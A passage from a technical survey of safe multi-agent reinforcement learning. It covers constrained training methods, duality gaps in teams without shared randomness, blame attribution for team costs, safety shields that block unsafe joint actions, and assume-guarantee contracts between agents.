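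The experiments were still encouraging. Gu and colleagues built tasks in which several agents control different parts of one simulated robot body and must keep it out of dangerous areas. Over five training runs per task, both of their algorithms started from unsafe policies and soon reduced the costs to about zero, while three algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. The added safety did limit reward, since neither algorithm earned more than HAPPO, the strongest of the unconstrained three, on any task.

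### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO is a popular algorithm for training teams on reward alone. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for harm, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$. It updates the agents in sequence, as MACPO does, but has no hard cost limit. Each agent learns from the combined advantage $A_R - \lambda A_C$, which favors an action only if its extra reward exceeds its extra cost multiplied by the current $\lambda$. Instead of using an explicit trust region, the algorithm clips the objective so that once the probability of an action has changed by more than a set proportion, changing it further in that direction does not increase the objective.

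This is simpler and takes less computation, because the algorithm never has to compute the matrix $H$. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues it generally earned more reward than MACPO, but its costs were less steady early in training, which they attribute to taking only five gradient steps per update. The multiplier also returns to zero at the start of every agent's update, so it cannot build up over many rounds as it did at the crossing. If five steps are too few for the multiplier to grow large enough to favour safe behaviour, the agent can stay over budget for a long time.

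### Teams without a shared coin

Prices can cause difficulties even with better estimates and smaller steps. At the crossing, the average of the alternating policies was the best feasible solution. This is true for any single agent with a cost budget, but not always for a team.

The relevant condition is strong duality. In the original problem, the opponent picks the price after seeing the policy. In the dual problem, which the price updates try to solve, the opponent has to pick the price first. The duality gap is the difference between the two values:

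$$\Delta = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) \;-\; \max_\pi\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The duality gap is never negative, and strong duality holds when it is zero. A single agent has no gap because it can mix policies. If it picks between two policies at random, its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of the two policies' rewards and costs. The achievable combinations of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points.

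Product policies do not form a convex set. In the two-action example, an even mixture of (1,0) and (0,1) needs a shared coin, just as at the crossing, because separate coins would produce the unsafe pair (1,1) a quarter of the time. A product policy for two agents with two actions each always satisfies

$$P(0,0)\,P(1,1) = P(0,1)\,P(1,0).$$

For the mixture, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4, so no product policy produces it. The two policies being mixed are both safe product policies.

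*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that this can create a duality gap. Its example has a single state and can be read as two drones inspecting two sites. An inspection succeeds only if both drones go to the same site, and each site needs a successful inspection in at least 1/16 of the steps.

- **With a shared coin**, the drones always go to the same site and use the coin to divide their time between the two. All their inspections succeed.
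- **With separate coins**, each drone has to visit the less popular site a quarter of the time, because 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. They then meet there in 1/16 of the steps and at the other site in 9/16, so only 62.5% of inspections succeed.

With the discounting in the paper, the team with a shared coin earns 2 and the team without one earns 5/4. The dual value is also 2, which gives a gap of 3/4. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, the problem is an ordinary team problem without constraints, which always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness and therefore no shared coin. So the dual value always equals what a team could earn with a shared coin, and the gap is exactly what the team loses by not having one.

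When Chen and colleagues ran the price updates on this example, the policy alternated between sending both drones to one site and sending both to the other. Each policy neglects one site entirely, so no iteration was feasible. The average would again be ideal, but this time both agents' rules change from round to round. If each drone tossed its own coin to choose between its two rules, they would go to the same site only half the time.

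Longer training shrinks only one of the two terms in the paper's bound on the constraint violation. That term falls with the square root of the number of iterations, while the other, $2\Delta$, stays. Chen and colleagues also tested an algorithm without Lagrange multipliers. In each round it checks the constraints, works on one that the team violates by more than a set tolerance, and improves the reward only if it finds none. On the drone example it came close to the best product policy from suitable starting points. On a second example it never satisfied the constraints from certain starting points, while the method with multipliers found the optimum in one iteration. Efficient methods exist for constrained problems with one agent and for unconstrained problems with a team, but Chen and colleagues know of none for constrained problems with a team.

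### A theorem that claims the opposite

A year earlier, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) had stated that strong duality does hold for teams. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which agents only partially observe the state. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, countably many possible observations, bounded constraint costs and an objective that is bounded on one side. For an optimal Lagrange multiplier to exist, some policy must also satisfy all constraints with room to spare. These assumptions do not rule out the drone example. Khan and Subramanian also stress that each agent randomises independently of the others, so the agents have no shared coin.

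Chen and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state, whereas Khan and Subramanian let agents use their whole history. This memory can replace a coin flip, because if the drones can see where they both went in the first step, they can use that random outcome to decide where to meet from then on.

But memory cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the gap remains when the drone task is shortened to a single step and there is no history to use. All the theorem's assumptions still hold. If each drone flips its own fair coin, both constraints are more than satisfied, because each site gets probability 1/4 and needs only 1/16. The best independent drones still succeed with probability 62.5%, and the dual value is still 100%. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof uses a minimax result that requires a convex set of policies, but the set of mixtures that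 the agents draw independently is not convex, for the same reason that the set of product policies is not. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) repeats the step and builds a learning method on the result.

The proof does work if the whole team uses one random draw before the episode to select everyone's policy. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) shows that agents who draw their policies independently can achieve only what they could by randomising each action as they go. With a joint draw and finitely many observations, they can achieve exactly as much as a coordinator who sends randomised instructions based on the information all agents share.

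| Source of randomness | Do mixtures stay in the class? | Strong duality |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own coin | yes | holds |
| Team, a separate coin for each agent | no | can fail |
| Team, one shared coin before each episode | yes | holds |

This remedy is easy to apply in many real teams. An engineer can load the same list of random numbers into every robot, and the robots need no further communication to stay coordinated as long as none of them loses its place in the list. However, the budget holds only on average over the draws. If the team mixes a risky policy with a cautious one, it runs the risky one in some episodes.

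### Who caused the violation?

A team budget also makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose three robots push a package towards a goal and it hits an obstacle. The team receives a single cost, which does not show which robot should have acted differently. If the training algorithm penalizes all three equally, it also discourages the two that were pushing in a useful direction, and the team may end up stuck in front of the obstacle.

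Zheng and colleagues developed SafeDiSTL to divide the cost according to influence. The method starts from a formula in signal temporal logic, which expresses rules about continuous quantities, such as distance, over time. For the rule "always keep the package at least 2 cm from every obstacle", the formula's robustness $\rho$ is the smallest margin during the episode, and it is negative if the team breaks the rule. The cost of an episode is the size of its worst violation.

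The method charges this cost in the steps where the worst violation so far gets worse. If the package is 2 mm too close in one step, 1 mm in the next and 5 mm in the one after, the increments $\Delta c_t$ are 2, 0 and 3. They add up to 5, the worst violation. To divide an increment among $N$ agents, SafeDiSTL computes how strongly a small change in each agent's action $a_{i,t}$ would have changed a smoothed version of the robustness, $\tilde\rho$:

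$$z_{i,t} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\rVert, \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad \tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\, w_{i,t}.$$

If the three robots have sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1 at the step where the cost increment is 3, they receive costs of 6, 1.5 and 1.5. The average is still 3, so the team's total does not change. Each robot learns from its share, while the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the undivided cost.

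The formula measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A robot that pushed the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushed it closer, so each robot has to learn by trial and error which way to push. The method also needs a simulator through which it can compute derivatives, or many extra simulation runs to estimate them. The shares add up correctly, but Zheng and colleagues note that learning from them does not give an unbiased estimate of the true cost gradient. SafeDiSTL therefore does not guarantee that the trained team keeps to its budget.

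Its evidence is experimental. In the package task, Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times and tested every team on 500 starting positions for each number of obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes in which the package reached the goal without any violation. The figure in brackets is the share without any violation, whether or not the package reached the goal. "Equal blame" is the best of four variants that blame all agents equally.

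| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 8.8% (10.4%) | 2.5% (4.5%) | 1.0% (2.6%) |
| MACPO | 0% (9.1%) | 0% (8.0%) | 0% (7.5%) |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% (33.4%) | 4.5% (22.8%) | 2.2% (21.2%) |
| Equal blame | 5.6% (75.3%) | 4.1% (73.3%) | 0.6% (70.8%) |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% (82.0%) | 16.2% (55.4%) | 3.5% (17.4%) |

The advantage is large with one obstacle, though the best method still breaks the rule in almost a fifth of episodes. The advantage nearly disappears with three obstacles, where SafeDiSTL's 3.5% varies by 2.3 points between training runs and MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids violations slightly more often. The equal-blame teams avoid violations in 70.8% of episodes with three obstacles but almost never deliver the package, which shows why safety figures need an accompanying measure of success.

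The comparison with equal blame is also the fairest test of the attribution formula, because the MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian baselines differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways: they count costs step by step and train a separate network for each agent. In a second task, four agents had to pass through narrow gaps without losing radio contact. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9% of episodes, against 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and at most 12% for equal blame, so attribution seems to help here too.

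The third task was traffic control, where six agents admit cars to a city centre that must not become overcrowded. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO and cut the time above the limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 48% and 42%. But an equal-blame variant that counted the worst violation, as SafeDiSTL does, completed 79%, with 0.5% of MAPPO's time above the limit. When it counted violations at every step instead, it completed 39%. In this task, how violations were counted affected the results, and dividing the blame brought no visible benefit.

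### Team limits, individual limits and limits in words

A designer can avoid the problem of blame by giving each agent its own budget, but this can rule out sensible uneven splits of the harm, as it did for the drones in the burning building. With a single team budget, training applies the same penalty to a point of harm whichever agent suffers it. Suppose one drone can avoid a point of heat damage by flying a minute longer, while another would need five minutes. Under a team budget, training will tend to send the first drone on the detour and let the second take the damage. Under separate budgets, each drone has its own penalty, and the second may be forced to fly the extra five minutes as well.

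E2C (2025), a training method for constrained teams, addresses this choice between team and individual constraints. It also addresses a problem with exploration. Agents penalized for every harmful mistake soon stop trying new things, and may never discover a way of working together that is both safe and useful. E2C therefore gives agents a bonus for reaching a wide variety of observations. The bonus can help the team find better policies, but it does not guarantee that those policies stay within the cost budget.

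All these methods need a cost function, and somebody has to write it. SMALL (2026) lets people state the constraints in natural language instead, for example "stay off the wet floor", and uses a language model to interpret them during training. This makes it much easier to add or change a rule, but it carries no formal guarantee. If $\hat c$ is the cost that the system infers from the sentence and $c$ is the cost that its author had in mind, the most one can say is

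$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\hat C}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big|c(s_t,a_t) - \hat c(s_t,a_t)\big|\Big].$$

Training controls only the first term on the right. It may increase the second, because a policy that earns reward where the system fails to detect a violation looks both productive and safe. An engineer who measured the error on examples from before training therefore has to measure it again on the trained team's behaviour.

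## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

A cost budget limits harm on average, so a team can stay within its budget and still have collisions. A shield is a component meant to prevent every collision by removing or replacing actions that would make a safety violation unavoidable. Engineers usually compute it from a model of the environment before training starts, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the agents learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices.

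### Computing a shield by hand

Take a single-file warehouse aisle, a grid four cells long and one cell wide. Robot A waits at the left end and has to get to the right, and robot B waits at the right end and has to get to the left. At each time step a waiting robot either enters or waits. Inside the aisle the robots run on a rail, where they move one cell per step and cannot stop or turn. They collide if they end up in the same cell or try to swap neighbouring cells. (Each end has separate bays for arriving and departing robots, so collisions happen only inside.)

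The model has 27 states, not counting arrangements the robots cannot reach. One is the collision, and in six others both robots are in the aisle and heading for each other.

1. Mark the collision as unsafe and remove it, which leaves 26 states.
2. Remove every state from which no joint action surely leads to a remaining state. In five of the six states with both robots inside, they collide in the next step whatever anyone wants, so 21 states are left.
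3. Repeat. With A in cell 1 and B in cell 4, the next step brings them to cells 2 and 3. That state is already gone, so this one goes too, which leaves 20.
4. Repeat again. In every remaining state the waiting robots can simply go on waiting, so nothing more drops out and the computation stops.

In symbols, let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of all states that can follow when the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$. Starting with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not unsafe, each round computes

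$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some joint action } a \,\}.$$

Because the model has finitely many states, the removals eventually stop. Game theorists call the set $W$ of remaining states the winning region. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computing time grows linearly with the size of the model. The shield allows a joint action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. For the aisle, this gives the following rules, which also hold when the robots swap roles.

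| Situation | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots are waiting | both wait, or one enters | both enter |
| A is in cell 1, 2 or 3 and B is waiting | B waits | B enters |
| A is in cell 4 and B is waiting | B waits or enters | nothing |
| A is across and B is waiting | B waits or enters | nothing |

A simpler safeguard that blocked only actions causing an immediate collision would let both robots enter together, making a crash two steps later unavoidable.

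This is the most permissive shield, which *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. Any further action could take the team out of $W$, to a state from which no behaviour is certain to avoid a collision. A designer can block more actions, provided at least one joint action remains allowed in every state of $W$. The designs for teams without central control all do this.

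### Why the policy does not matter

The team starts in $W$, which contains no unsafe state. Each state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action from $W$ leads back into $W$. So the team never reaches an unsafe state.

Since the argument doesn't depend on the policy, it covers an untrained team acting at random as well as a fully trained one. This is the stronger of the two guarantees that Zhao and colleagues distinguish. It holds only while the shield is in place. If an engineer removes the shield after training, safety depends on what the agents have learned.

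Sometimes the computation also removes the starting state, and then no shield exists. For instance, a drone in gusty wind may have no action that rules out a crash. Designers can then use a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the probability of a violation within $h$ steps would be at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the shield assumes the agent will play safe after the current step. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a four-step task where the agent can choose, at each step, a harmless action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could play safe from then on. An agent that takes it at all four steps fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%.

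### Dependence on the model

Suppose a real robot's wheels sometimes slip, so it stays in its cell for a step, but in the model it always advances. The shield lets B enter when A is in cell 4, because A should be on its way out. If A slips, the robots collide in cell 4. If the engineer had listed slipping among the possible outcomes, the computation would have removed the same states, but the shield would have made B wait until A had left the aisle.

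A model can be much simpler than the world it describes. The shield in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) uses only the relative positions of two robots, so the same shield works on four maps. But the model has to include everything that can affect safety, and this is easy to get wrong. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate models, and their environments were small grids with two agents.

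Learning the model from data avoids the manual work but weakens the guarantee. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) trained a neural network to predict the agents' next positions and computed shields from its predictions. The agents' safety rate, measured over time steps, stayed above 90% with four and with eight agents. That was better than the alternatives they tested but far from ruling out collisions. They acknowledge that their proof does not account for errors in the learned model.

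Recent work on single agents accounts more carefully for errors in estimated probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each estimate with a set of plausible values and computes the shield for the worst of them. The result is safe with high confidence, and the agent earns more reward as the number of samples increases. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield while the agent learns, but the agent may have to try actions the shield blocks to find out whether they are safe. For teams, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) learns the shield without being given a model or even a safety requirement. Such a shield can make violations rarer, but there is no proof that it prevents them all.

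### One shield for the whole team

When both robots are waiting at the aisle, whether A may enter depends on what B does in the same step. A central shield therefore collects the actions that all agents propose, checks them as one joint action and corrects it if necessary before any agent moves. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design for learning teams. Its shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, so if both robots try to enter, it holds back only one.

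A central shield can allow every safe joint action, but it needs the joint state and instant communication with all agents at every step. Its size also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a floor with 100 cells, the positions of two robots give 10,000 combinations and those of five robots give 10 billion. Even if computing time is linear in the size of the model, it therefore grows exponentially too. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. The two-robot shield of Melcer and colleagues initially had 71,130 states, many of them redundant, and a version for agents with momentum had 170,348.

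### Shields for regions and for groups

To get beyond two agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also designed factored shields, each of which monitors one region of the floor and whichever agents are in it. In a corridor of six cells, for example, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. A robot in cell 4 can move to cell 3 only if the second shield lets it leave and the first lets it join. Otherwise it stays put, so the second shield must keep other robots out of cell 4 until it has left.

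Agents still have to communicate, but only with nearby shields, and they lose time at the borders between regions. When one robot closely follows another that is about to cross into the next region, the follower's shield has no information on whether the next shield will admit the leader, so it has to hold the follower back. The rule that a refused robot stays put also requires robots to be able to stop at once, which the robots on the aisle's rail cannot do. Brorholt and colleagues point out that factored shields save little computation unless very few agents ever interact.

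ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four grid maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Each agent received 100 points for arriving and lost 1 for each move and 30 for a collision with the other agent. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes with CQ-learning, an algorithm that lets them act independently except where they tend to conflict. The table shows the average reward in ten test episodes after training, over ten runs, with collisions in brackets.

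| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 (0.4) | 93.9 (0) | 93.7 (0) |
| Pentagon | 89.0 (0.2) | 88.4 (0) | 84.9 (0) |
| MIT | 30.4 (0.9) | 73.9 (0) | 38.0 (0) |
| SUNY | 84.8 (0.3) | 88.4 (0) | 83.8 (0) |

Both designs prevented all collisions, as they should with a correct model. Agents with factored shields earned less reward than agents with the central one on every map, and only about half as much on the MIT map. But factored shields also work for larger teams. In two tasks with four agents, where a central shield was not feasible, they prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other.

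Dynamic shields have no fixed borders. In the design of Xiao and colleagues, each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge until the agents separate. If the whole team gathers in one place, it is again under a single central shield. New shields must be computed quickly during operation, so each one covers only the next $k$ steps.

A shield with a short look-ahead can fail to keep the agents safe. With $k = 2$, a shield for the aisle would let both robots enter, because they collide only in the third step. After the first step, no choice of actions can prevent the collision. In general, a look-ahead gives the full guarantee only if $k$ is larger than the number of rounds in which the full computation removes states, which is two here. Xiao and colleagues present a proof that their team is safe at every step, but it does not show that the agents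 still have a safe action whenever one shield expires and the next takes over. Brorholt and colleagues also note that a $k$-step look-ahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

Despite the gap, teams of four, eight and twelve agents had no collisions in testing when the model was exact and the agents could brake. Teams of twelve trained with collision penalties instead of a shield averaged between 27 and 44 collisions, depending on the task and algorithm.

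### A separate list for each agent

All these designs depend on communication. Melcer and colleagues removed it by giving each agent its own list of permitted actions for every state of the shield. As in the two-action example, any combination of choices from the lists must be safe, so some safe joint actions have to go. Their algorithm starts from a central shield and builds the lists one action at a time. With both robots waiting at the aisle, it could run like this:

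1. Start with one safe joint action, say "both wait". Each list now contains only "wait".
2. Try adding "enter" to A's list. The only new combination is that A enters while B waits. This is safe, so the action stays.
3. Try adding "enter" to B's list. Now both robots could enter together, so the algorithm rejects the action.

A may therefore enter or wait, but B must wait. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. This arrangement rules out B going first, which would also be safe, and if A never enters, B waits forever. If the algorithm had tried B's action first, B would have the right of way.

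Averaged over all states, the separate lists allowed almost as many joint actions as the central shield in the experiments. On the grid maps, where two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the separate lists 22.07. But this average includes many states in which the agents are far apart and hardly need a shield. The lists are more restrictive when agents are close together, and the actions lost in those states may be the ones that matter.

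To test the effect on learning, Melcer and colleagues trained two agents on each of the same four maps, with fixed and random starting positions. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, with ten runs per setting. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations in testing, while unshielded agents had up to 12.3 per 100 episodes. The agents with separate lists earned between 8 points less and 3 points more than those with a central shield, in a task where reaching the goal is worth 100. Melcer (2024) adds that the shielded agents also had no collisions during training, compared with thousands for unshielded agents.

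Separate lists work only if every agent can keep track of the shield's state without being told what the others did. The 2022 method therefore assumes that all agents make the same safety-relevant observations. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) drop this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. In their example, two agents each choose between $a_0$ and $a_1$. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action at $a_0$, agent 2 has to react to a difference it cannot observe. If the designer fixes agent 2's action at $a_0$ instead, agent 1 can adapt and the team is safe.

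The designer has to make compatible choices across all states that look alike to some agent, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to search for a compatible combination. The general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Their algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists.

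### Do shields hinder learning?

One objection to shields is that they keep agents from exploring. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can learn things in unsafe states that it would use elsewhere. A post-shield can also mislead the agent. If the agent chooses "enter", the shield changes it to "wait" and the learning algorithm credits the reward to "enter", the agent learns that entering earns the reward for waiting. The algorithm should credit the reward to the action actually carried out. Melcer and colleagues do this and also train the agent on an imagined copy of the step, in which its rejected choice receives a penalty.

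Agents under a shield spend no training time on behaviour that ends in a crash. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second drone, using a shield whose model assumed the second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded drone learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took, and both eventually earned similar rewards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent on slippery ground near lava. The shielded agent earned high rewards early in training, while the unshielded one reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement.

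Results for teams are mixed. In one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' two four-agent tasks, unshielded agents earned about as much as shielded ones. In the other, they earned more but had thousands of collisions. The strongest result in favour of shields comes from a task in which Melcer and colleagues gave two agents momentum but let them observe only their relative positions. With random starts, the agents with separate lists earned 80.5 points, those with a central shield 70.8 and those without a shield 33.2. Each violation carried a 30-point penalty, and the unshielded agents had 115.7 violations per 100 episodes, so penalties explain about 35 of the 47 points between them and the agents with separate lists.

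Whether a shield makes agents overcautious depends on how much risk it must exclude. In a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could push the drone towards buildings. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0$ forced the drone to fly round them, which lowered its final reward. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could pass between the buildings at a slightly larger distance, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield.

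It also depends on how well the shield uses what the agents observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) compares two shields for robots that cannot communicate. The cautious shield allows only moves that are safe in every situation the team might be in, so it often keeps the robots where they are. The permissive shield distinguishes situations by what the robots observe. In one test, two robots chose at random among their permitted moves on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, and each could observe its surroundings up to two cells away.

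| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which both robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 0% | 92.9% |

Both shields are equally safe, but a team using the cautious one reaches fewer targets than a team with no shield. Even trained robots did only slightly better under the cautious shield than random ones. The permissive shield sometimes ran out of moves that it could guarantee to be safe. This happened in 32.5% of runs when the robots could observe nothing around them. With three robots that observed only the neighbouring cells, it happened in 41.4% of runs, and extending their view by one more cell reduced the figure to 2.2%.

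## Contracts between teammates

Separate lists of permitted actions need no communication, but engineers still derive them from a central shield, which they can compute only for very small teams. Contracts can avoid this computation. A contract is a set of promises, one for each agent, that together imply the team constraint. Engineers give each agent a shield that makes it keep its own promise. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving that one agent keeps its promise on the assumption that the others keep theirs. It is easy to get wrong, because the proofs of two promises may each rely only on the other promise.

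### The car in the middle

Brorholt and colleagues explain the method with a platoon of cars, numbered from back to front. A random process drives the front car, and a learned agent drives each of the others. Once a second, every agent speeds up by 2 metres per second, slows down by the same amount or keeps its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between the two. The team is safe if every gap stays above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, they are damaged and stop.

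The obvious division of work, making each agent responsible for the gap in front of it, fails for car 2. Car 1, at the back, can keep its gap safe alone by leaving enough room to brake. But car 1 might run into car 2, and a damaged car can't control its gap to car 3. The computation therefore finds no shield for car 2, even if car 2 can observe the gap behind it, because it still can't make car 1 brake.

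A shield for car 2 does exist if we assume that car 1 never hits car 2. This assumption is justified because car 1's own shield enforces it. Brorholt and colleagues remark that human drivers reason the same way.

### Promises in a fixed order

Let $\varphi_i$ be the promise of agent $i$, and let $\langle A\rangle\, i\, \langle G\rangle$ mean that agent $i$, with its shield, guarantees $G$ whenever $A$ holds. The proof rule is

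$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\,1\,\langle\varphi_1\rangle \qquad \langle\varphi_1\rangle\,2\,\langle\varphi_2\rangle \qquad \cdots \qquad \langle\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_{n-1}\rangle\,n\,\langle\varphi_n\rangle}{\langle\text{true}\rangle\ \text{team}\ \langle\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\rangle}.$$

If an engineer proves every statement above the line, the statement below it follows. The steps are ordered so that each uses only promises already proved, which prevents circular reasoning. Agent 1 keeps its promise whatever the others do. Agent 2's proof assumes only that promise, and agent 3's proof can assume the promises of both agents 1 and 2.

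Each shield relies on what its own agent observes, so it must treat an observation as unsafe if any full state consistent with it is unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the two-action example where each agent observes only its own choice. An agent that has chosen 1 may be in the safe state (1,0) or the unsafe state (1,1). If the shields accepted this observation because (1,0) is safe, they would let both agents choose 1.

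Computing a shield for each agent takes much less time than computing a central one for the whole team. With speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, there are about 51,000 safe combinations of one agent's observations, about 162 million for three cars and about 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> for ten. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the distributed one 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, a single agent's shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it served all nine agents in a ten-car platoon.

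Agents can guarantee more than the team constraint requires. In a second case study, ten chemical production units pass material along a network to two consumers. No unit may overflow, and the last two, units 9 and 10, may not run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its one outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer draws. So every unit guarantees that it will not run empty, although the team constraint requires this only of units 9 and 10. Computing the shields took less than a second.

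### Training in the opposite order

The promises also simplify training. Without shields, a car's experience would depend on both the car in front and the car behind, which might hit it. The contract removes the dependence on the car behind. Cascading learning can therefore train one agent at a time, always choosing one that depends only on agents whose policies are already fixed. In the platoon, training starts just behind the front car and works towards the back, while the safety proof runs from back to front. The method does not apply if the dependencies form a loop.

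Brorholt and colleagues prove that each agent's observations have the same distribution in training as in the finished team, so no car has to adapt to teammates that are still changing. The drawback is that each agent minimises only its own cost. If each training step finds a unique optimum, the team is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. This is a weak property, because a team could still be Pareto optimal if the first car to learn drove jerkily to keep its own gap short and forced every car behind it to leave more room.

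In the ten-car experiment, the goal was to minimise the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Agents that chose at random among the actions their shields permitted had a total of 71,871, or about 80 metres per gap. Cascading learning reduced the total to 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap. A single shielded policy that chose for all nine cars did only slightly better than random choice, and further training did not improve it.

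Brorholt and colleagues also trained unshielded cars with MAPPO and a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The best of these teams had a cost of 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap, because its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. Many others still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly from penalties, while evaluation found no violations by the shielded teams. MAPPO is a different learning method and ran with default settings and no shield, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from cascading. In the chemical plant, where teams could not lower their cost by driving closer together, the lowest costs were 172 for cascading learning, 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a shielded central policy.

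### Promises in a circle

A fixed order fails when two agents each need a promise from the other. In the simulated warehouse queue described earlier, an unloaded robot sometimes cannot make way for a carrier unless the carrier also restricts its moves. Either robot can be the carrier, so whichever comes first may lack a promise it needs.

If each agent's promise relies on the other's, both promises can fail. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a short example. Two variables, $x$ and $y$, start at 0. One program waits until $y = 1$ and then sets $x$ to 1, while the other waits until $x = 1$ and then sets $y$ to 1. The first program's promise is "eventually $x = 1$", and the second's is "eventually $y = 1$". Each program keeps its promise if the other does, but when they run together, both wait forever and neither promise is kept.

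Rushby adds that engineers cannot just avoid circular dependencies, because real systems contain them. In one computer architecture, synchronising the clocks requires knowing which computers belong to the group, and establishing the group requires synchronised clocks. But synchronisation in one round depends on membership in the round before, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that. A sound proof rule follows the same pattern. Suppose that $P_1$ holds at each step if $P_2$ has held at all earlier steps, and vice versa. Both hold at the first step, since there are no earlier ones, so both hold at the second, and so on. Rushby checked the proof by computer. The rule covers promises that something is always true, but not promises such as "eventually $x = 1$", which set no deadline.

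Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that a sound circular rule cannot prove some true statements if it examines the components only one at a time. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) found a circular rule that is both sound and complete, but it needs additional assertions about the interface between the components. A rule can also avoid this limit by examining all the components together.

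### Certifying a whole contract at once

Adalat and colleagues take this route in contract shielding, which works as follows.

1. Write one temporal-logic formula for each agent as its promise, and check that the formulas together imply the team constraint. Only safety formulas qualify, so a run that breaks a promise does so at some definite step.
2. Translate each formula into an automaton that enters a "bad" state exactly when the run so far has broken the promise beyond repair.
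3. Combine the automata with the model of the environment. A state $x$ of this product records the situation of the whole team and the status of every promise.
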